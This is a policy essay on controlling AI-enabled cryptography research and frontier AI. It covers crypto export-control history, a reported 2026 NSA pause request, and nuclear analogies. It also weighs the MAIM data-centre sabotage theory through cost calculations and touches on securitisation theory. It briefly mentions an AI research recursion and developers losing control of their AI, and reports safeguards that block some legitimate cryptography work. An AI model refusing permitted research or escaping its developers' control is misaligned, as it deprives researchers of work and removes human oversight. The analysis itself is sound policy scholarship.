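The NSA had little competition in cryptography until the mid-1970s, when university researchers began publishing important results. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned an engineering society that presenting papers at an upcoming conference might break arms-export law. The agency said Meyer had acted alone. Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his group's work anyway, speaking in place of two students to protect them from prosecution.

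In 1978, the government issued secrecy orders barring two inventors, including the Wisconsin computer scientist George Davida, from discussing their own encryption devices. It withdrew both orders after protests. That same year, the Justice Department advised the White House that it was unconstitutional to use arms-export rules to stop researchers from publishing ideas about cryptography.

The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that authors send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. Submission would be voluntary, and authors could ignore the agency's comments. Davida was the panel's only dissenter. The arrangement did not stop the field from growing. In 1989, after the NSA objected to a Xerox researcher's paper on new ciphers, an activist who had a copy posted it on the internet.

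Encryption products were harder to export than papers because they were on the US Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles. A company needed a State Department licence to export them and could usually get one only for weak encryption. PGP, a free program for encrypting email, reached other countries soon after its release in 1991. Customs officials investigated its author, Phil Zimmermann, for about three years and charged nobody. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a textbook containing printed encryption code but refused permission for a disk with the same code. Volunteers later took PGP's source code abroad legally as printed books and scanned the pages.

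Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption method he had devised. Officials told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge held in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme unconstitutionally restrained it. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place. The case therefore never produced a binding appeal ruling, although another appeals court decided in 2000 that the constitution protects source code.

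President Clinton had already moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's civilian list at the end of 1996. This ended its legal status as a weapon but not the export licence requirement, which the department mostly removed in January 2000.

Bernstein's argument would be harder to make for model weights. A programmer can read source code to learn an idea, whereas weights are billions of numbers that mean very little to a reader. Governments also have more practical control over frontier models than over encryption. A good programmer could write a strong encryption program from a published paper, but rebuilding a frontier model from a paper also takes a great deal of computing power and data.

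### The reported request of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government and were withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) reports that the New York Times identified elliptic-curve cryptography, which is widely used to exchange keys and sign messages, as an area of concern.

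What the NSA asked of the companies is less certain. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carried a Reuters report in which two unnamed sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The NSA had also shared draft rules with the companies:

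- people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work;
- commercial users would have less ability to find weaknesses in encryption with AI;
- the NSA would get a first look at significant code-breaking results.

Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) also reported a request to pause, but said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

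The NSA denied on 8 December that it was slowing AI and described its work with the companies as protection against foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). It did not say whether it had made the request, as DiMolfetta noted. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) called the request a directive, which the evidence does not establish, but also said the NSA's legal authority for any restrictions was unclear. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the reports some indirect support when he told a podcast that the government had correctly decided it gets to choose how such research proceeds and who sees the results.

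If the reports are right, the NSA is again trying to influence research by people who do not work for it, and its first look would resemble the 1981 review. It would be much easier to arrange, because the agency needs the cooperation of a few companies in 2026 rather than researchers at many universities. These companies also want government contracts and saw the effects of an export control in June. They can then restrict everyone else by changing what their models will answer.

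Anthropic's policy now forbids customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography or to solve the mathematical problems it relies on. Grubbs, a cryptographer, reports that colleagues can no longer get frontier models to help with ordinary academic work that the same models would have done a few weeks earlier.

The draft rules mix the two kinds of classification. Security clearances and restricted findings belong to secrecy classification. A limit on what commercial users may do with a model is closer to weapon classification, because it applies to the capability even when all the information is public. A rule that stopped an uncleared mathematician from publishing a new attack would raise the same question as Bernstein's case, whether or not the mathematician used AI.

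The best reason for a pause is that a patch can't fix a mathematical weakness in encryption. Engineers have to replace the affected encryption everywhere, which Anthropic and OpenAI hope to finish doing in their own systems in the first half of 2027. A few months of silence could therefore protect a lot of data. But one of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Two months would be about two-thirds of that lead if the gap is the same in codebreaking and Chinese companies are doing the same research. Nobody has published evidence on either point.

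### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control exports connected with "intrusion software". They wanted to stop companies such as Italy's Hacking Team and the makers of FinFisher from selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. They defined the term as software that evades a computer's monitoring or protective measures and then either takes or changes data or makes a program follow an outsider's instructions.

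The controls covered the systems for creating, delivering and directing intrusion software, and the technical knowledge for developing it. They did not cover the software itself, partly because a victim who travelled abroad with an infected phone would otherwise have been exporting it.

Security researchers objected strongly to the control on knowledge. To repair a flaw, a software company has to know how somebody could exploit it, and an attacker needs much the same information. When the Commerce Department proposed an American version of the rule in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences to keep reporting and discussing flaws across borders.

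The American government went back to the other members, and in December 2017 they exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. A workable American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, with a further exemption for much ordinary security work.

The controls had some effect on spyware companies. Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export permit in 2016, so the company needed separate approval for each sale outside the European Union. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But the trade continued, because a licence requirement can only stop sales that the licensing government wants to stop. Israel, which is not a member but follows the list, licensed exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware, and several governments used it against journalists.

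Spyware companies sell a finished product to a small number of governments, so officials can review each buyer. Officials could not review every user of a frontier model that millions of people use, most of them for help with ordinary programming. A model with few approved users, like Mythos 5, is more comparable to spyware.

### The January 2025 rule on model weights

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could use an exemption. The rule did not cover open-weight models, or closed models less capable than the best open-weight one. It therefore combined a capability-based test, which used computation as a rough measure of capability, with an incremental-risk test.

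The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries placed in a less favoured tier. The rule never applied, so nobody knows what effects it would have had.

Its threshold looked doubtful within a week of publication. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. A common estimate of the calculations used in training is six times the model's active parameters times the number of tokens in its training data. For the model underlying R1, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly one-thirtieth of the threshold.

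The Export Control Reform Act requires officials to consider three things before they control an emerging technology: how far other countries have developed it, how the control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, applies these considerations to AI and concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. She thinks this is why officials had mostly controlled hardware.

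Executive Order 14409 avoids one weakness of the 2025 rule. It bases its threshold on tests of cyber capabilities, so a developer cannot escape it merely by training more efficiently. However, the 2025 threshold was public, so any company could work out whether the rule applied to it.

### What tends to go wrong

Definitions that describe a technology by what it does often also cover harmless work. The Wassenaar members found that theirs covered reports of software flaws. Anthropic accepts that its new cryptography safeguards may block permitted research in number theory and complexity theory, although it expects them to affect fewer than six in 100,000 sessions on its Opus models. That share is small partly because very few of its customers are cryptographers, so it does not measure how much of a cryptographer's work the safeguards block.

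Controls can deprive defenders of tools or leave them with worse ones. To satisfy the export rules of the 1990s, American companies built deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption into their products, and many servers still accepted it long after the controls ended. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick some browsers into using it, a method they called FREAK. About a third of encrypted websites were vulnerable at first. Restricting AI models could also hurt defenders, because engineers who have to replace old encryption in a hurry would benefit from a model that can analyse the new attacks. Grubbs expects large companies to negotiate exceptions while start-ups and independent researchers go without.

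Unclear laws can also harm research. In 2015 HP withdrew from a Tokyo hacking contest that awards prizes for demonstrating new flaws, because it found Japan's version of the Wassenaar rules too difficult to comply with. One of Reuters' sources now says some foreign cryptographers fear they will be forbidden to see their own work. Such losses are hard to measure because nobody can count the papers researchers decided not to write.

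Controls on American products leave room for foreign ones. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, when the American controls were still in force. The security expert Christopher Soghoian made the same objection to the NSA's reported plan, telling Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". But the count did not measure whether the foreign products were as good as the American ones, and even Chinese models that are good at finding flaws may be worse at codebreaking.

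A fixed threshold gets out of date. In the early 1990s American companies could easily export encryption with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. A French researcher broke a message with such a key in eight days in 1995, using about 120 computers. A Berkeley student broke another in three and a half hours in January 1997, using about 250. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation an AI model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if a model needed 10²⁶ calculations in January 2025, an equally capable model would need about an eighth as many two years later, well below the threshold.

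Secrecy can hide mistakes and sometimes deliberate weaknesses. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) gives the Clipper chip of 1993 as one example. The chip was meant to encrypt phone calls while letting the government listen with a warrant, and its encryption method was secret. The next year Matt Blaze, an outside researcher, found that users could defeat the government's access by trying about 65,000 codes, because the check protecting that access was only 16 bits long.

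Castro's other example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that the NSA helped get into a government standard. Outside researchers suspected a back door in 2007, but NIST withdrew the method only after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks. By then, unknown hackers had altered the version in Juniper Networks' security products so that they could use a weakness that had suited the NSA.

Partial secrecy causes trouble too. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that conflicting warnings about encryption unsettled markets for a week in December 2026. Bitcoin lost more than 20% of its value, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). Investors knew that something was weak, but not what or by how much. Days earlier, Schneier (2026) had pointed out in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that a result can astonish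 cryptographers without letting anyone read real messages. He also described the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose experts will review code-breaking results found by AI. Such a group could tell the public how serious a weakness is without publishing the method.

### When controls have worked

The strongest precedent for the NSA's reported request is a case in which secrecy worked. In the 1970s IBM designed DES, which became the American standard for encrypting data. IBM's researchers had discovered a powerful way of breaking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and made DES resistant to it. After discussions with the NSA they kept the method secret, and university researchers did not publish it until about 1990. The United States had an advantage over other countries for about fifteen years, and DES protected its users against the attack even though they did not know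 about it.

DES also shows why people distrust the NSA. The agency favoured a key of only 56 bits, and in 1998 a civil-liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that could find a key in under three days. Wheatley quotes Soghoian's complaint that outsiders never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge at the NSA, though with DES it was apparently both.

A discovery stays secret for long only if others are slow to make it too. In the early 1970s, GCHQ mathematicians invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but academics had published the idea by 1976 and a practical method by 1977, so GCHQ's lead lasted only a few years. AI probably makes rediscovery faster. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography within months of each other, though they have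 not disclosed whether they found the same ones. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. In the joint statement, Anthropic also cites Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The risk of theft is another argument for a short delay, because a pause leaves less to steal. VandeHei, who approves of the government's approach, reports that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the American companies' results. A pause helps most if it has a fixed end, such as the date by which banks and governments should have replaced the weak encryption, and if the people replacing it can still use the best models.

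Controls can also stop people who make little effort to get around them. In the 1990s, anyone determined to get strong encryption could find it, but millions of people outside the United States used weak encryption because it came with their American browser. This reduced their privacy and helped signals intelligence agencies. Identity checks and safeguards on a frontier model may similarly stop careless criminals. They would do much less against a group like Vapor Panda, which used ARTEX and could choose another model.

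Control works best when the controlled thing is physical and few people can make it. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, found that the encryption controls had been reasonably effective for American hardware but that software was much harder to contain. For AI, advanced chips are the nearest equivalent of enriched uranium, since training a frontier model takes thousands of them and only a few companies can make them. Controls on chips can slow the training of a new model, but they do little about one whose weights are already public. Cremean expects only limited benefits even from hardware controls and warns that they may be counterproductive in the long run.

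## The comparison between advanced AI and nuclear weapons

Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to enriched uranium, but politicians and researchers often compare AI as a whole to nuclear weapons. According to Gibbons (2026) in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, this analogy now dominates government speeches, policy debates and the news, although writers have proposed at least fifty others. In September 2026, a candidate to lead the United Nations called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

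People use the comparison to argue for different policies. Some want the US government to race for advanced AI as it once raced for the atomic bomb. Others want an international inspection agency. Still others expect rival states to hold each other back by threatening sabotage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

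### Six properties compared

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Matters most for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Enriched uranium or plutonium, which nobody can copy | Scarce chips, but trained weights that anyone can copy | Arms control, secrecy |
| Signs of progress | Test explosions that other countries detect | Visible data centres, hidden results | Deterrence, arms control |
| Owners | Governments | Mostly private companies | Arms control, secrecy |
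| Uses | Destruction, largely separable from civilian power | Research, programming, office work and hacking, often with the same model | Arms control |
| Threshold | A country has a working bomb or it doesn't | Many skills that improve gradually | Deterrence |
| Tracing an attack | Easy for a missile | Hard for covert sabotage | Deterrence |

Arms-control inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they have no way to count the copies of an AI model. A company could delete its weights in front of inspectors and keep another copy on a hidden disk. Many researchers therefore favor controlling chips, though Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material.

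In 1949 an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test within days. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions. A government that has to guess may attack too early or too late.

Private ownership complicates both treaties and secrecy. Gibbons points out that only the American president can order a nuclear launch, while the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that others may later use to do great harm. A government that signs a treaty has to make its companies obey, and the June export controls suggest the US government could do this quickly. Secrecy is harder because the companies employ foreign researchers and sell to customers around the world.

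A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations, but if it gave up its best AI models, it would also lose their help with medical research and software repair. This makes governments less willing to accept limits on AI. An attack on a data centre could also do more harm to bystanders, because banks and hospitals may depend on the same computers.

Deterrence also needs some agreement about what would trigger a response. An AI company might automate half of its research this year, 60% next year and 70% the year after, without taking any step that clearly justified an attack. If a training run failed, the company's engineers might not know whether the cause was sabotage by a foreign agency or a hardware fault.

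### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that equals or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive field. All 12 members voted for the report, according to the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. They wanted Congress to allow multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give AI equipment the "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of other defence work. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission gave no specific investment strategy. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

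The army took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, which is an encouraging precedent for speed. But the government built the project's factories, closed whole towns to outsiders and was the only customer, whereas the commission's programme would mostly pay companies to speed up their existing work.

The Manhattan Project is a less encouraging precedent for keeping a lead, because Soviet spies worked inside it. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that key ideas about AI would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, and that these leaks would keep rivals close behind. An essay in Lawfare argues that AI capabilities will spread even faster than earlier weapons did, so a temporary lead would bring only small rewards.

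Governments can also misjudge whom they are racing. The United States began the Manhattan Project partly because it feared a German bomb. In late 1944, Allied investigators found that Germany was far from having one, but the project continued.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues against an open American attempt to dominate through AI because it would alarm China and could provoke China to sabotage the project.

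### What nuclear control needed

In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its envoy Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work from the mine onwards, and could inspect any country. No government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

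The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan's inspections and the loss of its veto, and it wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. Under the plan, it would have had to stop its own programme in return for a promise from the only country that already knew how to build the weapon. According to research that Hatz reviews, Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Chinese leaders would have the same reason to reject an agreement that froze AI development while American companies were ahead.

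The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, was less ambitious and much more successful. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any, and in return could get help with civilian nuclear technology. By then the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other, and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an idea of what stability would mean.

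The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to build them. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors count it, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. They aim to detect when about 8 kilograms of plutonium goes missing, roughly enough for one bomb. The system can fail when a country hides an entire site. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a secret weapons programme, so the agency later sought wider rights to visit undeclared places. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb three years later.

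Countries accepted these inspections partly because they revealed little else, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns hardly anything about the country's tanks or aircraft, but one who examined a frontier model closely enough to detect military use might learn about its algorithms, its training data and the armed forces' plans for it. Vaynman and Volpe say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, where any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose too many secrets.

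### An atomic agency for AI

The leaders of OpenAI proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2023. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), former Irish president Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the international agency that inspects chemical weapons, cite nuclear weapons as evidence that governments can manage global dangers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a framework with independent oversight by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

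Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks such an agency is unlikely because the technology's spread would be so hard to control (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). Most of the studies Hatz reviewed also express doubt that governments could simply copy the IAEA, citing the speed of AI development, the importance of private companies, and the lack of an event like the bombing of Hiroshima that would convince everyone of the danger.

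An agency that inspected chips would avoid some of these problems. Hatz describes research by Mauricio Baker, who argues that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if governments prepared the methods in advance and focused on hardware. Inspectors might compare the chips in a data centre with a declared list and check records of how the owner used them, without examining the model itself.

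But a fixed limit on computing power would go out of date as training became more efficient, just like the threshold in the 2025 rule on model weights. The agency would have to keep lowering its limit until it was inspecting ordinary companies. The 8-kilogram figure for plutonium does not have this problem, because the physics of a bomb does not change.

### The argument for deterrence by sabotage

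Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, later explained the argument in more detail:

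1. A country that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons so fast that it might dominate every rival, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use the AI peacefully. They would also be in danger if the country lost control of it.
3. The most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds a better one.
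4. Rivals can interfere. Data centres are large and hard to hide, security at most AI companies is poor, and chip supply chains are fragile.
5. Rivals would therefore threaten to stop the project, starting with covert sabotage and moving up to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.
6. A government that expected this would avoid a bid for dominance and have a reason to accept inspections.

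MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that a state threatens to act before its rival finishes an AI project, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

### When sabotage looks worthwhile

A simple calculation shows what the theory depends on. Let p be the chance that a rival's project would bring it dominance, L the loss if it did, and s the chance that sabotage would stop it. Let C be the cost of acting, e the chance that sabotage leads to war, and W the cost of that war. Sabotage looks worthwhile when

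p × s × L > C + e × W

The left side is the loss that sabotage can be expected to prevent, and the right side is its expected cost.

With the invented values p = 0.3, L = 100, e = 0.05, W = 200 and C = 0, the expected cost of an attack is 10. If the chance that sabotage works, s, is 50%, the expected benefit is 15 and the state attacks, but if s is 30%, the benefit is 9 and the state does not. The decision changes when s passes one third, and nobody could estimate the chance that a secret attack on an unfamiliar data centre would succeed that precisely.

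Uncertainty about p matters just as much. Suppose s is 0.5 but intelligence analysts can say only that p is between 0.1 and 0.5. The benefit is then anywhere from 5 to 25, so two officials could read the same report and recommend opposite decisions. If the rival will soon move its chips underground and cut s to 0.15, the benefit will fall to 7.5 even if p rises to 0.5. A state that expects this has a reason to attack now.

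A believable threat may also fail to deter. Suppose the developer values dominance at 100, spends 2 on the project and would lose another 200 in a war. If it expects sabotage and a 5% chance of war, its total expected loss is 12, made up of the 2 it spends and 10 from the risk of war.

| Chance that sabotage works | Rival's expected benefit, against a cost of 10 | Developer's expected gain | Result |
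|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6, so it does nothing | 30, against a cost of 2 | The developer builds unopposed |
| 0.5 | 15, so it attacks | 15, against a cost of 12 | The developer builds anyway, and the rival attacks |
| 0.8 | 24, so it would attack | 6, against a cost of 12 | The developer gives up |

With these numbers, sabotage must work more than 60% of the time to deter the developer. War is most likely when sabotage works between one third and 60% of the time, because the rival has reason to attack but the developer is not deterred. The two sides may also disagree about the chance of success, s. If the developer believes s is 0.2 and the rival believes it is 0.5, the developer will go ahead without expecting an attack, and the rival will attack.

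### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that AI could bring dominance. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a country with far better AI could not safely invade one with nuclear weapons. The invader would have to find and disable all the weapons at the first attempt, in an operation it could never fully rehearse. If missile defences improved, the weaker country could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities. A few nuclear weapons make North Korea very dangerous to invade, even though it is tiny compared with the United States. If Fearon's argument reduced p from 0.3 to 0.1 in the example above, the benefit of sabotage would fall to 5 and the state would have no reason to attack.

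Hendrycks and Khoja reply that superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence, and that its owner's greatest advantage would be how quickly it produced one new weapon after another. Fearon is more convincing about the practical obstacles. But Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND, another contributor to the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought p was 0.3 might still start a war.

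A similar disagreement concerns how large a lead any country could get. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney observed that China was only about six months behind and could steal American models. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that six months could be decisive once AI systems do the research. Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. Mythos Preview's cyber results were well above the earlier trend, so sudden jumps happen. But only three months after AISI reported Mythos Preview's first complete attack on its main test network, it reported one by a Chinese model.

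Other critics doubt that a rival would know when to act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt superintelligence development, considers fully automated research a very late line to draw, because a recursion might be over before anyone could respond. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the theory is circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also argues that a rival's progress would be difficult to see.

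Hendrycks and Khoja respond that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They add that vague limits can work. The United States, for example, has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that limit. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because everyone would notice a blackout, but a rival might not notice progress inside a laboratory.

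The doubts about whether sabotage would work are harder to answer. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from one after an attack. In the war games that Abecassis had seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, add that a developer threatened with sabotage may as well continue, because it would lose about as much by giving up the project as it would from a successful attack.

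Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats would be useful even if a developer carried on, because it would have to spend money on protection and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They may be right, but slowing a rival and learning its intentions achieves less than preventing the project. A three-month delay would be valuable only if the side making the threats used it to catch up or negotiate.

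Sabotage could also lead to a much larger conflict. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China might be too frightened to act. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better digital defences could leave missiles as the only effective threat. In the invented example, if strikes on data centres raised e to 0.2, the expected cost would be 40. The benefit would be at most 30, even if the strikes were certain to work, so the threat would not be believable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

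Hendrycks and Khoja attribute these dangers to racing to superintelligence in general, and say their proposals for inspections and agreed steps of escalation would reduce them. They are right that a frightened government might attack without the theory. But Mazarr worries that the theory would make attacking a rival's AI an accepted policy, with each side watching the other for the moment to strike. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that this reverses nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first.

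States have sabotaged nuclear programmes, but few of these cases are close parallels to sabotaging a rival's advanced AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond, and North Korea had few. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear plants in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

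The critics propose several alternatives. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, protect their own data centres, and try not to fall far behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons. MIRI prefers to stop dangerous development much earlier, by monitoring chip factories and large concentrations of chips.

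Protecting data centres conflicts with MAIM, which works only if they remain vulnerable. Whether to protect them depends mainly on p. If a lead in AI would bring only moderate advantages, protection would remove a reason for war at little risk. If a lead could bring dominance, or if a developer could lose control of its AI, strong protection would also shield the most dangerous project from anyone who wanted to stop it.

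### Cyber weapons and biotechnology

Cyber weapons and AI models share several properties that nuclear weapons lack. Both are software, so thieves can copy them, as the leak of EternalBlue showed. Private companies develop many of them, and their users can often hide their identity. States constantly break into each other's networks without going to war, which suggests that sabotage of AI projects might become a routine nuisance, as in the MIRI war games, rather than lead to a standoff like that between two nuclear powers.

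The comparison is weaker on durability and range of uses. An exploit loses most of its value once users patch the flaw, whereas a frontier model can look for another flaw and can also write a report or help design a drug.

Biotechnology is closer to AI than nuclear weapons are in its mixture of benefits and dangers. The same laboratory skills can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and they are spread among companies and universities. An engineered virus could also escape its makers' control, which a stored warhead cannot do by itself. Fearon expects AI's worst effect on security to be helping individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction, and biological weapons are among his main concerns.

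The history of biological arms control is discouraging. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the weapons but set up no body to inspect for them. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outside scientists could not establish the cause until the 1990s. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would expose company secrets without reliably catching cheats. Vaynman and Volpe object to inspecting AI models for almost the same reason.

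Biotechnology offers one practical model for private AI companies. Many firms that make DNA to order check the requested sequence and the customer before shipping. Anthropic does something similar when it screens requests to Fable 5 or limits who can use Mythos 5. Both kinds of screening fail if the customer can get the same thing from a supplier that doesn't check, or make it at home.

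## How AI came to be treated as a security matter

A politician who compares AI to nuclear weapons is usually trying to persuade people that ordinary regulation is not enough. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, known as the Copenhagen School, called this kind of persuasion securitisation. Their book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) explained how it works and made it a standard idea in the study of international politics.

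### The theory and its critics

Securitisation in the book has four elements. A securitising actor, often a political leader, declares that something threatens the survival of a "referent object", meaning whatever needs protection, such as a state. An audience has to accept the claim. The actor can then take an exceptional measure, such as emergency powers, that people would not tolerate in normal politics.

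The declaration alone is a "securitising move". It succeeds when the audience accepts it widely enough to make an exceptional measure politically possible, even if nobody takes the measure. For example, the United States warned its allies for months that equipment from the Chinese company Huawei endangered their phone networks. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks, so the American move had failed. Britain banned the company in July, but mainly because new American sanctions had made Huawei's supply of chips unreliable, so the ban does not show that Britain had come to accept the American warning.

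Desecuritisation returns an issue to ordinary politics, where people can bargain over benefits and drawbacks. President Clinton did this in part when he moved commercial encryption from the list of munitions to the civilian export list. Wæver generally prefers desecuritisation, because people find it hard to argue with a leader who says that survival is at stake.

A rival group, the Paris School, focuses less on speeches. Didier Bigo and others studied police officers, border guards and intelligence staff, and argued that these people make something a security matter through their daily work with watch lists, databases and budgets. On this view, a minister's speech may only describe what officials have been doing for years.

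Another objection is that the theory can't be used to determine whether a threat is real, a question its founders deliberately left out. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) explains that successful securitisation means only that the portrayal of a threat was persuasive. Rita Floyd, a British political scientist, has tried to fill this gap by setting out when securitisation is justified, and one of her conditions is that the threat exists. For AI, only evidence such as laboratory tests and investigations of intrusions can settle whether it does.

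### Threats and risks in American texts

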